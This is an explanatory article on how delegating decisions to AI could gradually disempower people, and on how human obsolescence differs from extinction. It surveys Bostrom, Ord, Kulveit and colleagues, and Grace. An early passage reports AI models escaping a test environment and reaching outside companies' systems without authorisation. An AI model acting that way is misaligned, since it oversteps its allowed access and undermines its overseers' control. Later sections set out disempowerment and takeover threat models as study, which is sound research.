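# Losing human decision-making to AI through convenience, and how human obsolescence differs from extinction

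## What does it mean to lose decisions through convenience?

People have always let others make decisions for them. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that plan, advise and act extend this practice to matters that, until recently, only another person could handle. Some researchers worry that people could, without anyone forcing them, hand over so many decisions to these systems that humans would stop shaping their own goals and institutions, while remaining alive and perhaps comfortable. Names for this worry include enfeeblement, human obsolescence and gradual disempowerment (a step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation). Other thinkers believe that handing over many decisions would be right.

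### One decision in four stages

A woman whose 84-year-old father can no longer manage alone in his house might start by asking an AI system what home care costs in his town, what the state will pay and how quickly his illness tends to progress. The system has some influence because it chooses which facts to mention first, but she still works out what the options are, what matters most and what to do.

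A few weeks later she asks for options. The system offers a live-in carer, a nursing home near her office, or a room in her own flat. She still chooses by her own standards, but from a list she did not write. If the list leaves out moving to his town for two years, she may never think of it.

Then she asks for a recommendation. By now the system has her payslips, her calendar and her father's medical records, and it recommends the nursing home. She only has to decide whether to accept. To rank the options, the system had to weigh her father's wish to stay at home against her working life. Unless she told it how to weigh them, the weighting came from its training.

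Finally she connects the system to her email and bank account and lets it act without being asked. It switches her father to another physiotherapist, declines a family lunch that clashes with his check-up, moves her visits to every other Sunday, and sends her a summary. She now decides little beyond whether to read the summary and whether to leave the arrangement running.

Engineers grade how much a system does without a person. The oldest scale that *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) mentions has ten levels, and Sheridan and Verplank devised it for remote-controlled undersea work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses five levels for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions with software tools as well as answering questions. Each level is named after the user's role. An operator makes the plans and calls for help, a collaborator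 shares the work, a consultant gives preferences while the agent leads, an approver steps in when the agent needs permission, and an observer watches. The scale measures how much an agent does without its user, which the paper treats as the developer's choice, since a developer can make even a very capable agent ask before every step. It does not measure how hard the user thinks, so if the daughter says yes to every recommendation, the system can rank very low in autonomy and still be making the decision.

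Agents that act on a user's behalf are ordinary products by late 2026. On 19 October, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* said that big technology companies seem to release a new AI assistant almost daily, and named Muse from Meta, Gemini from Google and dots from OpenAI. These launches don't show how much people rely on the assistants. In technical workplaces, according to *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026), an agent may read a simulation's logs and change its settings, update the record of a security incident, or restart a service in a computing centre. Security tests better show what the strongest models can do. Hochman (2026), in *AI may not take over the world*, reports that OpenAI models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, escaped their test environment and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company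 that hosts AI models. Anthropic's models also reached outside systems without authorisation, and Google's Gemini reportedly reached those of three companies. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey from September, still says that no fully autonomous agents are in operation, but it bases this on a 2025 work, which is old for this field.

### Four terms

Delegation means letting another person or system carry out a task or make a decision for you. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, stress that the delegator hands over authority and responsibility as well as work, and that somebody has to answer for the outcome. Careful delegation has limits. In an example from *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), an owner called Alice lets her agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times, after which the permission lapses. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which deals with agents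 that use people's online accounts for them, defines delegation as something the user can revoke. A user who cannot withdraw the permission has come close to giving the account away.

Deference means adopting someone's judgment because they gave it, rather than because one has seen the reasons for it. A person can delegate without deferring, as the daughter does if she picks the nursing home herself and has the system fill in the forms. If she instead takes the system's word that the nursing home is best but makes every phone call herself, she defers without delegating. Deference can become a habit. Researchers who study organisations use the term "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions that people carry out without thinking once they have accepted an authority. Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea to AI agents that comply too readily, but people can also have such a zone towards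 an AI.

Authorship of values means forming and revising one's own goals and moral views rather than receiving them ready-made. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) describes something very close to this as a set of skills: letting things strike us as important before calculating any use for them, putting a vague unease into words, committing ourselves without guarantees, and making and keeping promises with others. Rousse gives the example of the phrase "sexual harassment", which helped women recognise a pervasive mistreatment and organise against it. Before the phrase existed, a system that served women's stated preferences would have had little information about the mistreatment.

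On this view, people produce their values by practising these skills, so an AI can't simply read finished values from their heads. A system that always drafts the argument and preselects the best option removes the occasions for practice. Rousse's argument is philosophical and includes no measurements. It doesn't condemn AI as such, since a system could also help the daughter find words for what bothers her about the nursing home and then leave the rest to her.

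Human obsolescence is a state in which humans are alive but no longer needed for, or able to influence, the decisions that shape their future. In *Technological Change and Human Obsolescence*, Danaher uses the word more broadly, to mean no longer being useful or used for some goal. The "human computers" who once did arithmetic for scientists and armies became obsolete in this sense when digital machines surpassed them, even though they could calculate as well as before. Danaher doubts that humans could become obsolete at everything, because they keep finding new purposes, and he thinks much obsolescence would be welcome. He gives chess as a favourable example, since people still enjoy the game although machines have long outplayed them.

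Decisions may be a harder case than chess, because people play chess largely for the sake of playing, while most people who vote on a budget want to affect the budget. Danaher's *Automation and Utopia* (2019) includes a similar problem in its list of threats from automation: people may become passive recipients of well-being who no longer change anything themselves.

### When delegation becomes a loss

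Most delegation does no such damage. As *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) points out, everybody relies on pilots, translators, judges, farmers and engineers, and on infrastructure they barely understand. A patient who follows a doctor's advice still says what she wants from the treatment and can ask another doctor. A driver who follows a map still chooses the destination. A calculator's answer is easy to check, and few people think a good life requires doing long division themselves.

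Relying on AI for decisions may weaken people's own skills, but the evidence is unsettled. Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat—Just Not the Way You Think*, an essay from 2023, predicts that people who hand their judgments to algorithms will gradually lose the capacity to make them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a study of AI use and critical thinking that surveyed people only once and relied on self-reports. Such a study cannot show that AI use caused a decline, and the review treats lasting skill loss as an open question. It puts more weight on whether people can still judge the result. For example, someone who has forgotten long division has not lost much if they still notice when an answer is absurd.

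Delegating decisions to AI would mean losing them if people handed over the choice of goals as well as means, nearly everyone did this for nearly everything, and nobody could take the decisions back.

When people let an AI choose the means, it is easy to miss that it has begun to choose the goals too. Hochman imagines an AI system called Solomon, which has no wishes of its own but is very good at solving problems. A city asks it how to reduce traffic jams, and it retimes the lights. Someone asks how to halve road deaths, and it proposes automatic speed restrictions in cars. To bring deaths to zero, it proposes a ban on driving. To stop terrorism, it requests everyone's messages, locations and purchases, and warns that its solution will be 40% less effective without them. Each time, people click "Accept". They only ask Solomon about means, but its answers also settle how much freedom and privacy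 a saved life is worth, without anyone in the story deliberately deciding that.

How widely people defer to AI matters because it affects who is left to object. When one patient defers to one doctor, other doctors, relatives and courts can still catch a mistake. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a catalogue of AI risks, says that people who delegate key decisions may feel disempowered or lose the ability to shape a fulfilling life. Others can notice and help if this happens to only some people, but if nearly everyone relies on the same kind of system for nearly everything, the people who would have noticed are relying on it too.

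Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) state in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegating decisions to AI does not by itself permanently disempower people, who may keep real decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The loss becomes permanent only when none of these offers a realistic way back, and people could still be prosperous at that point. A legal right to withdraw would not be enough to prevent this. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) describe a process in which each choice to rely on AI is sensible by itself but makes acting without AI slightly harder. After enough such choices, a society may lack the skills and social structures needed to go back, even if it sees the danger.

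The loss would be very different without any one of these features. If all of humanity gave up mental arithmetic for good, it would lose a means but none of its goals. A monk who lets his abbot set his aims for life doesn't affect anyone else's aims. A country that let an AI choose its goals for a year would be running an alarming experiment, but the loss wouldn't be permanent if the country could really stop afterward.

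### Comfort, competence and competition

People might come to leave decisions to AI for quite different reasons. The daughter could compare nursing homes herself, perhaps just as well, but it would take three evenings. If she delegates the comparison to save those evenings, she does it for comfort, which is convenience in the strict sense.

She might also delegate because the system is better at the job than she is. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), gives an extreme example in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. An AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and backs it with an argument about physics that no human can follow. People can either approve the design and see whether the consequences are good, or refuse and permanently give up a large range of things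 the AI could do for them. Approving it isn't lazy and may well be correct, so this reason for delegating is much harder to argue against than comfort.

Pressure from competitors affects even those who would rather not delegate decisions to AI. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, compares a company that declines to adopt AI with a clothing company that keeps its manual looms while others use industrial ones. Managers may adopt AI because their rivals have, even if they think doing so is neither pleasant nor wise.

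In real cases these reasons mix, and people often use "convenience" loosely to mean all of them. Machines don't force anyone in any of these cases. Competition does compel people in a way, but the pressure comes from other people's choices. The reason also affects how much anyone can do alone, since a person can give up a comfort without anyone else doing so, while a company that resists alone may lose to its competitors and go out of business.

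### Early versions of the idea

In Forster's short story *The Machine Stops* (1909), comfort makes people dependent on a worldwide Machine. They live alone in underground rooms, where it supplies food, music and conversation at the touch of a button. No one understands the Machine as a whole any more, and when it breaks down, its inhabitants die with it. Forster also mocks deference through a celebrated lecturer who urges his audience to prefer second-hand ideas to direct observation, and tenth-hand ones if possible.

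Christiano's March 2019 blog post *What failure looks like* attributes the loss mainly to machine learning's uneven competence, reinforced by competition. Machine learning makes measurable goals, such as fewer reported crimes, easier to reach than the goals people care about, such as less crime. In this scenario, human reasoning slowly loses its power to steer society, and states that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano was describing what would happen if alignment failed, not forecasting that it would. In the comments, Christiano wrote that people would more likely than not solve enough of the problem to avoid catastrophe, and that this slow phase might be brief in any case.

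The best-known use of the word "enfeeblement" is in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, but the word is slightly older. The computer scientist Stuart Russell warned of enfeeblement in a 2019 book, comparing humans to "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines" (quoted by Rousse). *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, listed human enfeeblement as a type of risk, partly because weakened people and institutions might mishandle other dangerous technologies. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a scenario in which problems grow faster and more complex, people give up more and more functions to AI "out of convenience", and they lose both their know-how and their reasons to learn. Humanity survives and there is no coup, but people end up completely dependent on AI, neither flourishing nor in effective control.

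## How does human obsolescence differ from extinction, and can it lead there?

People survive in most of these early scenarios, but researchers often discuss these scenarios alongside human extinction because the term "existential catastrophe" covers extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. Someone who accepts this definition can still doubt that an obsolete humanity would have lost that much. However, some researchers think people without influence would not survive for long.

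### Where obsolescence fits in the classifications

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". He sorts these risks by how they relate to technological maturity, the point at which productivity and control over nature come close to the highest level that is feasible. This gives four classes:

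- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never gets there, because civilisation collapses for good, keeps collapsing and recovering, or levels off too early.
- Flawed realization: humanity gets there, but in a way that yields only a small part of the value it could have had, and nobody can put this right afterwards.
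- Subsequent ruination: humanity gets there with good prospects, and later developments ruin them permanently.

Human obsolescence would usually count as a flawed realization, since AI systems that ran the economy would presumably go on improving technology. Bostrom divides flawed realizations into two kinds. In an "unconsummated" realization, a civilisation develops mature technology but never puts it to good use. In an "ephemeral" one, it uses the technology well for a while and then degenerates, for instance through economic competition within a large population of machine intelligences. A golden age in which people slowly lost their influence to competing AI systems would fit the ephemeral kind.

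If the AI systems kept everything as it was, obsolescence would look more like stagnation. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), which uses an older classification, lists Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose characters are comfortable, as a case of this sort. The older classification also includes "whimpers", in which an advanced civilisation drifts gradually and irrevocably towards losing nearly everything we value. Bostrom had in mind evolutionary pressures on a posthuman civilisation, not people delegating everyday tasks to AI. But he adds that a whimper could take a very long time to play out and still depend on choices made in the near term, as people who worry about gradual disempowerment also believe.

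Obsolescence is hard to place in Bostrom's 2013 scheme because he defines "humanity" as intelligent life that originated on Earth, whether or not it belongs to our species, and discusses machines replacing biological minds as one way "humanity" might reach maturity. Under this scheme, losing human control is therefore not a flaw in itself. Someone who cares only about how much value exists might see no catastrophe if AI systems built a magnificent civilisation while eight billion people lived comfortably and just watched.

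Bostrom also points out that he defines extinction and stagnation in purely descriptive terms, whereas flawed realization and subsequent ruination require a value judgment. Two people who agree on every fact about an obsolete humanity could therefore still disagree about whether an existential catastrophe had happened, though not about whether humanity had gone extinct.

In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) uses a simpler scheme, which sorts catastrophes by the kind of world humanity gets locked into. It could be a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or a world where civilisation is intact but stuck in a terrible form with little or no value (unrecoverable dystopia). Obsolescence leaves both humans and civilisation in place, so if it is a catastrophe in this scheme, it is a dystopia.

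EA Forum's *Dystopia* explains that Ord then divides dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. An undesired dystopia is one that nobody wants. For example, the writer Scott Alexander imagined a society in which everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and must join in killing anyone who breaks either rule. Every citizen hates the system, but nobody can safely be the first to stop. An enforced dystopia is one that some people want and impose on the rest, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. A desired dystopia is one that most people want.

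Obsolescence could take any of these forms, depending largely on why people handed over their decisions. If companies and governments handed them over only because their rivals did, obsolescence could be undesired. If a small group controlled the AI systems and shut everyone else out, it would be enforced. If people did it for comfort and were pleased with the result, it would be desired.

### Why a comfortable version could count as a dystopia

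A world can be dystopian even if the people in it like it. Ord gives three examples, which Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes. A world might never recognise some grave injustice and so continue it forever. It might lock in a single fundamentalist religion. Or people might deliberately replace themselves with something, such as machines that cannot feel, without realising that it is much less valuable. In each case, the inhabitants approve of their world because of a mistake they can no longer discover.

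A comfortable, freely chosen obsolescence fits this pattern if people have let AI systems decide what is worth wanting. Their satisfaction would then be poor evidence that things had gone well. Bostrom makes a similar point by imagining a genie that reliably grants humanity one wish for its future. Even if everybody agreed on the wish, they could pick a future that looked best at the time but was badly flawed.

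In Bostrom's most extreme example, people hand over more and more of their work, and eventually their thinking, to AI agents or to uploads, which are computer emulations of human minds. Each step makes society more productive. But these agents and uploads might have no conscious experiences, either because computers cannot have them or because competition favours minds without them, since writing an agent's goals down explicitly takes less computation than steering it with pleasure and pain. The society would then contain structures more intricate than anything that exists today, but no one in it would feel anything. Its inhabitants might still insist that they are conscious and that their lives are worth living.

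The EA Forum article classifies this society as a desired dystopia. The label fits how people get there, since they want each piece of outsourcing, but it fits the final state less well because nobody is left to desire anything. The example also goes further than obsolescence, in which humans are still alive and have experiences. It does show that a series of welcome choices can end in a world that nearly everyone would reject if they saw it in advance. The exceptions would be people who hold some moral views that give priority to preventing suffering, on which a world without feeling may be no catastrophe.

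Many milder cases would not qualify as existential catastrophes. Ord leaves the threshold vague but says that in an existential catastrophe the greater part of humanity's potential is gone and very little remains. If people permanently lost a third of what they could have achieved, Ord's term would not cover the loss. Such a loss might not be a disaster in the ordinary sense either. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* defines a global catastrophe loosely, but 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of economic damage would clearly be enough. A desired dystopia need not cause any sudden rise in deaths or damage, and perhaps nobody living in it would recognise it as a catastrophe.

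In a 2024 podcast interview with Lex Fridman, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguished three kinds of AI risk. In existential risks, everyone is dead; in suffering risks, everyone wishes they were dead; and in "ikigai risks", people's lives have lost their meaning. *Ikigai* is a Japanese word for what makes a person's life worth living. Yampolskiy worries that people may have nothing left to contribute once AI systems are more creative than they are and can do every job.

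This use of "existential" is narrower than Bostrom's or Ord's, since it covers only death. Ikigai risk also differs slightly from obsolescence, because it concerns whether people find their lives meaningful, while obsolescence concerns what they can influence. Danaher's chess players, for example, could find plenty of meaning in a world they had no say in. The three risks are also not mutually exclusive. The *Venn diagrams* essay describes a society that is content with itself but contains huge numbers of suffering digital minds, because it fails to see that their suffering matters.

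### Relative and absolute disempowerment

All these schemes classify where humanity ends up. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of loss that could occur on the way.

In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but lose their share of influence. Human workers' share of national income shrinks towards zero, but people still gain from growth because they own shares or because governments pay them, perhaps through a universal basic income. The economy thrives by the usual measures, but a growing part of it serves purposes that have nothing to do with people. In the end, nearly all activity might consist of building computing facilities and running calculations that no human understands. Kulveit and colleagues count this as an enormous loss of potential even if nobody's standard of living falls.

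Kulveit and colleagues compare a possible future for human culture to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have better tools and a wider audience for their art than ever, and stronger ties with one another. Their cultures are in some ways more vibrant than before, yet they are marginal within the states that surround them. Human culture as a whole might one day flourish in a similar position, while machines produce and consume most other culture. Kulveit and colleagues do not think this would obviously be bad in itself, but they worry that people would be much less able to correct the course of culture if it became harmful.

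In absolute disempowerment, people in a rich economy struggle to secure even basic needs or freedoms. Food and housing may become unaffordable while entertainment costs almost nothing. In culture, AI systems might use people as a resource in ideological battles that those people barely follow.

Absolute disempowerment doesn't have to mean going hungry. Kulveit and colleagues also include people who are "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence", like cattle on an industrial farm. These people have the necessities of life only as long as something else has reason to supply them. People who are relatively disempowered might eat just as well, so the two conditions would be hard to tell apart from a distance. The difference is whether people could still do anything about it if the food stopped coming.

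### Losing influence and losing it for good

These losses are existential catastrophes only if they are permanent. In their October 2026 analysis of how AI could end humanity, Sienicki and Sienicki define two quantities to separate the size of a loss from its permanence.

One variable, *H*, is the influence people have at a particular time. It runs from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence). People have influence in this sense if they can, in practice, shape important goals, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI systems operate. They don't need to supervise every action. The scale only indicates a direction, and nobody has calibrated it.

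The other is *Q*, the probability that people avoid permanently losing their influence, given that some hazardous process is under way. The probability of permanent loss is then 1 − *Q*. Unlike *H*, which describes a state of the world, *Q* is a forecast and means little without a stated time period.

The two can differ widely, as an example with invented numbers shows. In a world called Lease, AI systems make nearly all the large decisions in government and business, so *H* is only 0.2. But every AI system's mandate lapses after five years unless people renew it, several unrelated suppliers compete, and enough people practise running the courts and the power grid to take over in an emergency. In a second world, called Drift, people still vote on budgets and often overrule their AI advisers, so *H* is 0.6. But the last engineers who can run the grid by hand are retiring, every ministry uses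 the same AI system, and nobody has checked whether the country could manage without it.

Suppose that in any five-year period Lease has a 1% chance of passing a point of no return, and Drift a 20% chance. *Q* for fifty years is then the chance of getting through a single period, raised to the tenth power.

| World | Influence now (*H*) | Chance of passing the point of no return, per five years | Chance of avoiding it for fifty years (*Q*) |
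|---|---|---|---|
| Lease | 0.2 | 1% | 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% |
| Drift | 0.6 | 20% | 0.80¹⁰ ≈ 11% |

Drift would score higher than Lease in a survey of how much say people have, but people in Drift are much more likely to lose that say permanently. If Drift passes the point of no return in year ten, people may vote on a budget the following week with as much influence as before, but they will have no realistic way to stop the decline that follows. In Lease, people could have little influence for decades and still regain it.

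Lease is also risky in the long run. At a constant 1% risk per period, the chance of never having passed the point of no return falls to about one half after some 345 years. A society like this would be safe indefinitely only if the risk kept shrinking, because even a low constant risk makes passing that point almost certain eventually.

People may disagree about when the catastrophe in Drift happens. Sienicki and Sienicki require that human influence itself also be gone, which would put the catastrophe some time after year ten. Ord, writing about climate change, dates an existential catastrophe to the moment when humanity's potential is destroyed, even if the effects come much later. By that standard, the catastrophe happens in year ten, perhaps with no visible sign at the time.

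It is hard to prove that people have lost their influence permanently. A low *Q* does not prove it, just as poor odds do not mean that a patient has already died. A long period without recovery does not prove it either. To prove it, someone would have to explain why people could never regain their influence, even by means nobody has thought of yet. Permanence is much easier to establish for extinction, because nobody would be left to reverse it.

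### How lost influence could end in extinction

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, thinks obsolescence would often lead to extinction, which would make the distinction between them matter less. Grace (2026), in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, starts from the usual argument for expecting extinction: people will build AI that does everything better than they do, will make it into agents that pursue their own goals, and will fail to give those agents the right goals. The basic problem is that humans then have to get resources and influence in a world where more capable agents have different goals.

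An AI system could respond to this by killing everyone, but Grace calls that a wild corner case of using competence to get one's way. People usually get their way by earning salaries, investing, forming alliances, persuading others and taking part in politics, and more capable agents could beat them at each of these. If people lost only their jobs, Grace thinks the upheaval would be excruciating but would probably not lead to extinction. She finds it implausible, though, that people would be unemployable and still do well at political strategy and persuasion, so unemployment would be only the most visible part of a general loss of power.

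Grace's argument connects unemployment with powerlessness more firmly than powerlessness with death. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by David Krueger and five co-authors, says more about the last step. It argues that the loss of human influence would be global and permanent, and that because human flourishing takes a substantial part of the world's resources, this loss could plausibly lead to extinction or something similar.

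They describe two economic routes. The more direct one is competition for land, energy and raw materials. An AI-run company can outbid a farmer for a field if it can earn more by covering the field with solar panels for a data centre than the farmer can by growing wheat. Without anyone intending harm, the price of food rises while the prices of many other things fall, and people with little income buy less food.

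The other route is neglect. People depend on long supply chains for goods such as medicines, fertiliser and spare parts for waterworks, and companies maintain these chains because people can pay. If people account for a shrinking share of spending, companies may turn to more profitable business with AI customers. Some goods might first become expensive, and later companies might stop making them.

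Societies have treated people terribly before without dying out. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that every earlier economy and state relied on people, so one that failed to keep them alive eventually collapsed. An economy that ran without human labour could let people die and carry on.

All this makes mass poverty and mass death more plausible than extinction. People need far fewer resources to survive than to flourish, so losing the resources to flourish doesn't by itself imply extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that humans live in many different places, depend on infrastructure to different degrees, and can adapt. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain how even subsistence farmers in remote mountains would die out, since the closure of fertiliser factories may barely affect them.

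Competition for land could explain complete extinction in a way that neglect does not. Being spread out helps people survive a disaster that misses some places, but it helps much less against an industry that keeps expanding and has a use for every place, including the mountains. Complete extinction therefore seems to require an unrestrained AI economy that grows until it has a use for nearly all the land or energy on Earth. That is a much stronger assumption than the loss of most jobs, but it is not absurd if human labour no longer limits economic growth.

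### When the systems fail instead

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a different gradual route, which she calls "accumulative" risk, in which many lesser harms from AI add up. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises her 2025 account. Her "perfect storm", which has the acronym MISTER, combines manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security and to shared knowledge, surveillance and a loss of trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights. In this scenario, the harms slowly weaken a society's resilience until a sequence of events it could once have withstood causes an irreversible collapse.

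*Gradual Disempowerment* and Kasirzadeh's scenario both describe a gradual process in which harms in one part of society worsen those in another, but their endings are almost opposite. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, the economy may work extremely well but no longer serve people, which Ord's scheme would class as dystopia. Kasirzadeh's scenario would count as collapse, because the economy stops working.

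This also affects the chance of extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that a collapse of civilisation doesn't imply that everybody dies, and a severe collapse might also destroy the power stations and chip factories that AI systems depend on. The survivors would be poor, but they might make their own decisions again. In a working economy run by AI, people would not regain control by accident in this way. It is worse than either case if people hand over everything, forget how to do it themselves, and then the systems fail. This is how the inhabitants die in Forster's story.

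Jedlička thinks both accounts make the decline too smooth. They include many feedback loops that make things worse and none that slow the decline, so society drifts into disaster without meaningful opposition. Historically, people have fought over new technologies and redirected them. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI may set off major conflicts before such AI exists, and AI's course could then branch, reverse or change abruptly.

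Jedlička's objection is a strong one against any confident forecast, and it is especially relevant to extinction, since people may tolerate a slow loss of influence but are unlikely to overlook rising food prices. It is strongest for the early stages, when opposition could still change the outcome. Strikes work because employers need the workers, and revolts have often succeeded because soldiers refused to shoot. If people began to resist only once they were hungry, and machines already did the work and the policing, neither strikes nor revolts would achieve much.

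### What might keep powerless people alive

People could lose their influence and still live safely, for several reasons. The simplest is that the AI systems might want them to be safe. Grace herself accepts that unemployment need not lead to extinction if people build AI that cares about them in the right way. An aligned AI economy could set aside farmland and keep the waterworks running for the same reason that people maintain nature reserves, or for better reasons.

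This reply assumes more than AI systems that obey their owners. Even if every system did exactly what its owner asked, a mining company's system would still bid for the farmer's field, and a rival that held back would lose business. Kulveit and colleagues therefore say that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. The systems, or the institutions that direct them, would have to protect the interests of people in general, including those who own nothing, and keep doing so under competition. If this worked, people would avoid extinction but would still be obsolete, since their safety would depend on the goodwill of others.

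Property rights might protect people even if AI systems had no goodwill toward them. People own nearly everything today. If they kept their land and shares, they could live on rent and dividends from an economy that had no use for their work, much as many pensioners do. AI systems that traded with one another might have their own reasons to keep property secure, and might avoid robbing humans because doing so would weaken the rules.

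This reply works only if people own property. Billions of people own little apart from their ability to work, and they would depend on somebody else to redistribute wealth to them. Owners must also be able to keep what they have. Grace expects AI to outcompete humans as informed investors as well as workers, so people might lose their wealth through a long series of legal but unfavourable deals. Finally, somebody has to enforce the law. Kulveit and colleagues note that states have seized property and revoked rights before, sometimes within a few years. Pensioners today can vote, and they have children and grandchildren whose work the state needs. Owners in an automated economy might have nothing comparable to back up their claims.

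The last reply is that people would need very little of what an AI economy produces. If that economy grew large enough, a tiny share of it could keep all of humanity in luxury, and leaving people that share would cost almost nothing. Suppose the economy grows a thousandfold while the human share of income falls from 100% to 1%, and the population stays the same. The average person would then be ten times richer.

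But the amount of land has not grown. If humans and AI companies all spend the same fraction of their income on land, its price rises a thousandfold as well. Humans could then afford only 1% of the land, including land for growing food, even if they had ten times as much of everything that grows with the economy. The reply works if technology lets people feed themselves from that little land, or if AI industry expands mostly where people don't live, such as deserts or outer space. It also works if people already own the land, because then the higher price makes them richer. That wouldn't protect tenants or the grandchildren of owners who had sold.

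## How could many convenient choices add up to a loss of control?

Owning land or shares may protect people who have already lost their influence. The most developed explanation of how they could lose it comes from Kulveit and colleagues. They published it in January 2025 and presented a shorter version, *Position* (2025), at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July. In their account, AI systems mostly do what their users ask. None conspires against anyone, and AI doesn't have to improve in a sudden leap.

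### The argument in six claims

1. Large societal systems, such as economies and governments, broadly give people what they want today. They don't do so automatically.
2. Two things keep them doing it: deliberate human actions, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems' need for human work and thinking.
3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
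4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively and make the outcomes worse.
5. The systems depend on one another, so trouble in one can cause trouble in the rest.
6. If several of them drift far enough, especially together, people become unable to command resources or influence outcomes. In the extreme they can't even keep themselves alive.

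The first claim is modest. Wars and pollution count against it, but people have on the whole become more numerous, richer and longer-lived, which is roughly all the claim requires. The later claims are much bolder, and the sixth describes a world nobody has seen.

### Influence through wages and purchases

Institutions are explicitly aligned with people when people steer them on purpose, and implicitly aligned when they serve people because they depend on human work and cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues use coffee as an example. People want coffee and will pay for it, so farmers grow it and ships carry it across oceans without anyone planning the world's supply.

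Customers deliberately steer the coffee trade when they switch to a better café. The trade also serves people in a way that no customer intends, because it depends on pickers, drivers and baristas. Employers have to pay these workers enough to turn up, and the workers spend the money on whatever they want. They can also quit, go on strike, or refuse to serve something they think is unsafe.

Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70% of US gross domestic product (the value of everything the country produces in a year) and labour's share of it at about 60%. The two figures are linked because most people buy things with their wages. If machines did all the work in the coffee trade, the baristas would lose their wages and then most of their influence as customers, even though they would still have the right to buy coffee.

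One objection is that machines have been replacing workers for two centuries and most people have ended up richer. Kulveit and colleagues accept this, but they think it happened because growing economies still needed people for other work. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, likewise note that automation used to create new tasks for people about as fast as it removed old ones, but they cite evidence that new work has not always kept pace over the past four decades. If AI can do the new tasks too, we can infer less from the good record of earlier machines. It doesn't follow that things would go badly. Kulveit and colleagues say implicit alignment is easy to overlook because we have never seen an economy without it, which is also why their third claim is hard to test.

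Modern economies already support many people who don't work. A commenter on *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* asks why this happens if institutions only look after people they need. Another answers that workers care about relatives and friends who don't work. That concern can't be enough on its own to protect people once hardly anyone works.

Tom Davidson, who studies how small groups might use AI to seize power, raises a harder objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Human wages may vanish, but if AI systems earn nothing, everything they produce becomes income for their owners, who are people. Humans would then receive 100% of income, though far fewer of them would share it. Paying AI systems wages might not change much, because they could multiply so easily that competition would push their pay down to the cost of the computers they run on, leaving them nothing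 to save.

Kulveit replied that people can receive an income in name but have little say over it. The British tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, and it descends from officials who collected customs for the king in about the 13th century. Kings then had a lot of say in what the customs were and could spend the money, but the present king has almost no say in either.

I think both are partly right, because they are talking about different things. Davidson points out that competition gives owners no reason to give up their property. An owner can stay competitive by telling the AI systems to make as much money as possible and never checking on them. But such an owner is rich and decides nothing about how the economy runs, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Whether this counts as a loss of control depends on whether the owner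 could still step in.

### Why organisations would replace people

Kulveit and colleagues describe four pressures, and a motor insurer that employs people to assess claims could feel all of them.

The first is competition, which the clothing company with manual looms also faced. An insurer whose staff are slower than a rival's AI may lose even customers who would prefer to have a person review difficult cases.

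AI systems are also easy to copy. It takes years to train a good assessor, and her experience leaves with her when she retires. Once one AI system can do her job, the insurer can run ten thousand copies of it for the price of the computing power. AI could therefore replace workers much faster than looms or tractors did, since those had to be built one at a time.

Regulation can also favor the AI. The assessor's employer must follow rules on pay, working hours and dismissal, and usually pay taxes on her wages. Few such rules apply to software, and lawmakers tend to be slow to write new ones, so the AI may be cheaper even where it is no better.

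The fourth pressure can start before the AI is good at the job. A student who expects machines to assess claims by the time she qualifies will study something else, and the insurer, expecting the same, will close its trainee scheme. When the current assessors retire, nobody can replace them, and the insurer has to rely on AI even if the AI is worse than everyone expected. Of the four pressures, this one does the most to make the change hard to reverse, but it is also the most speculative because it depends on how people respond to forecasts. A shortage of assessors might instead raise their pay and attract students back.

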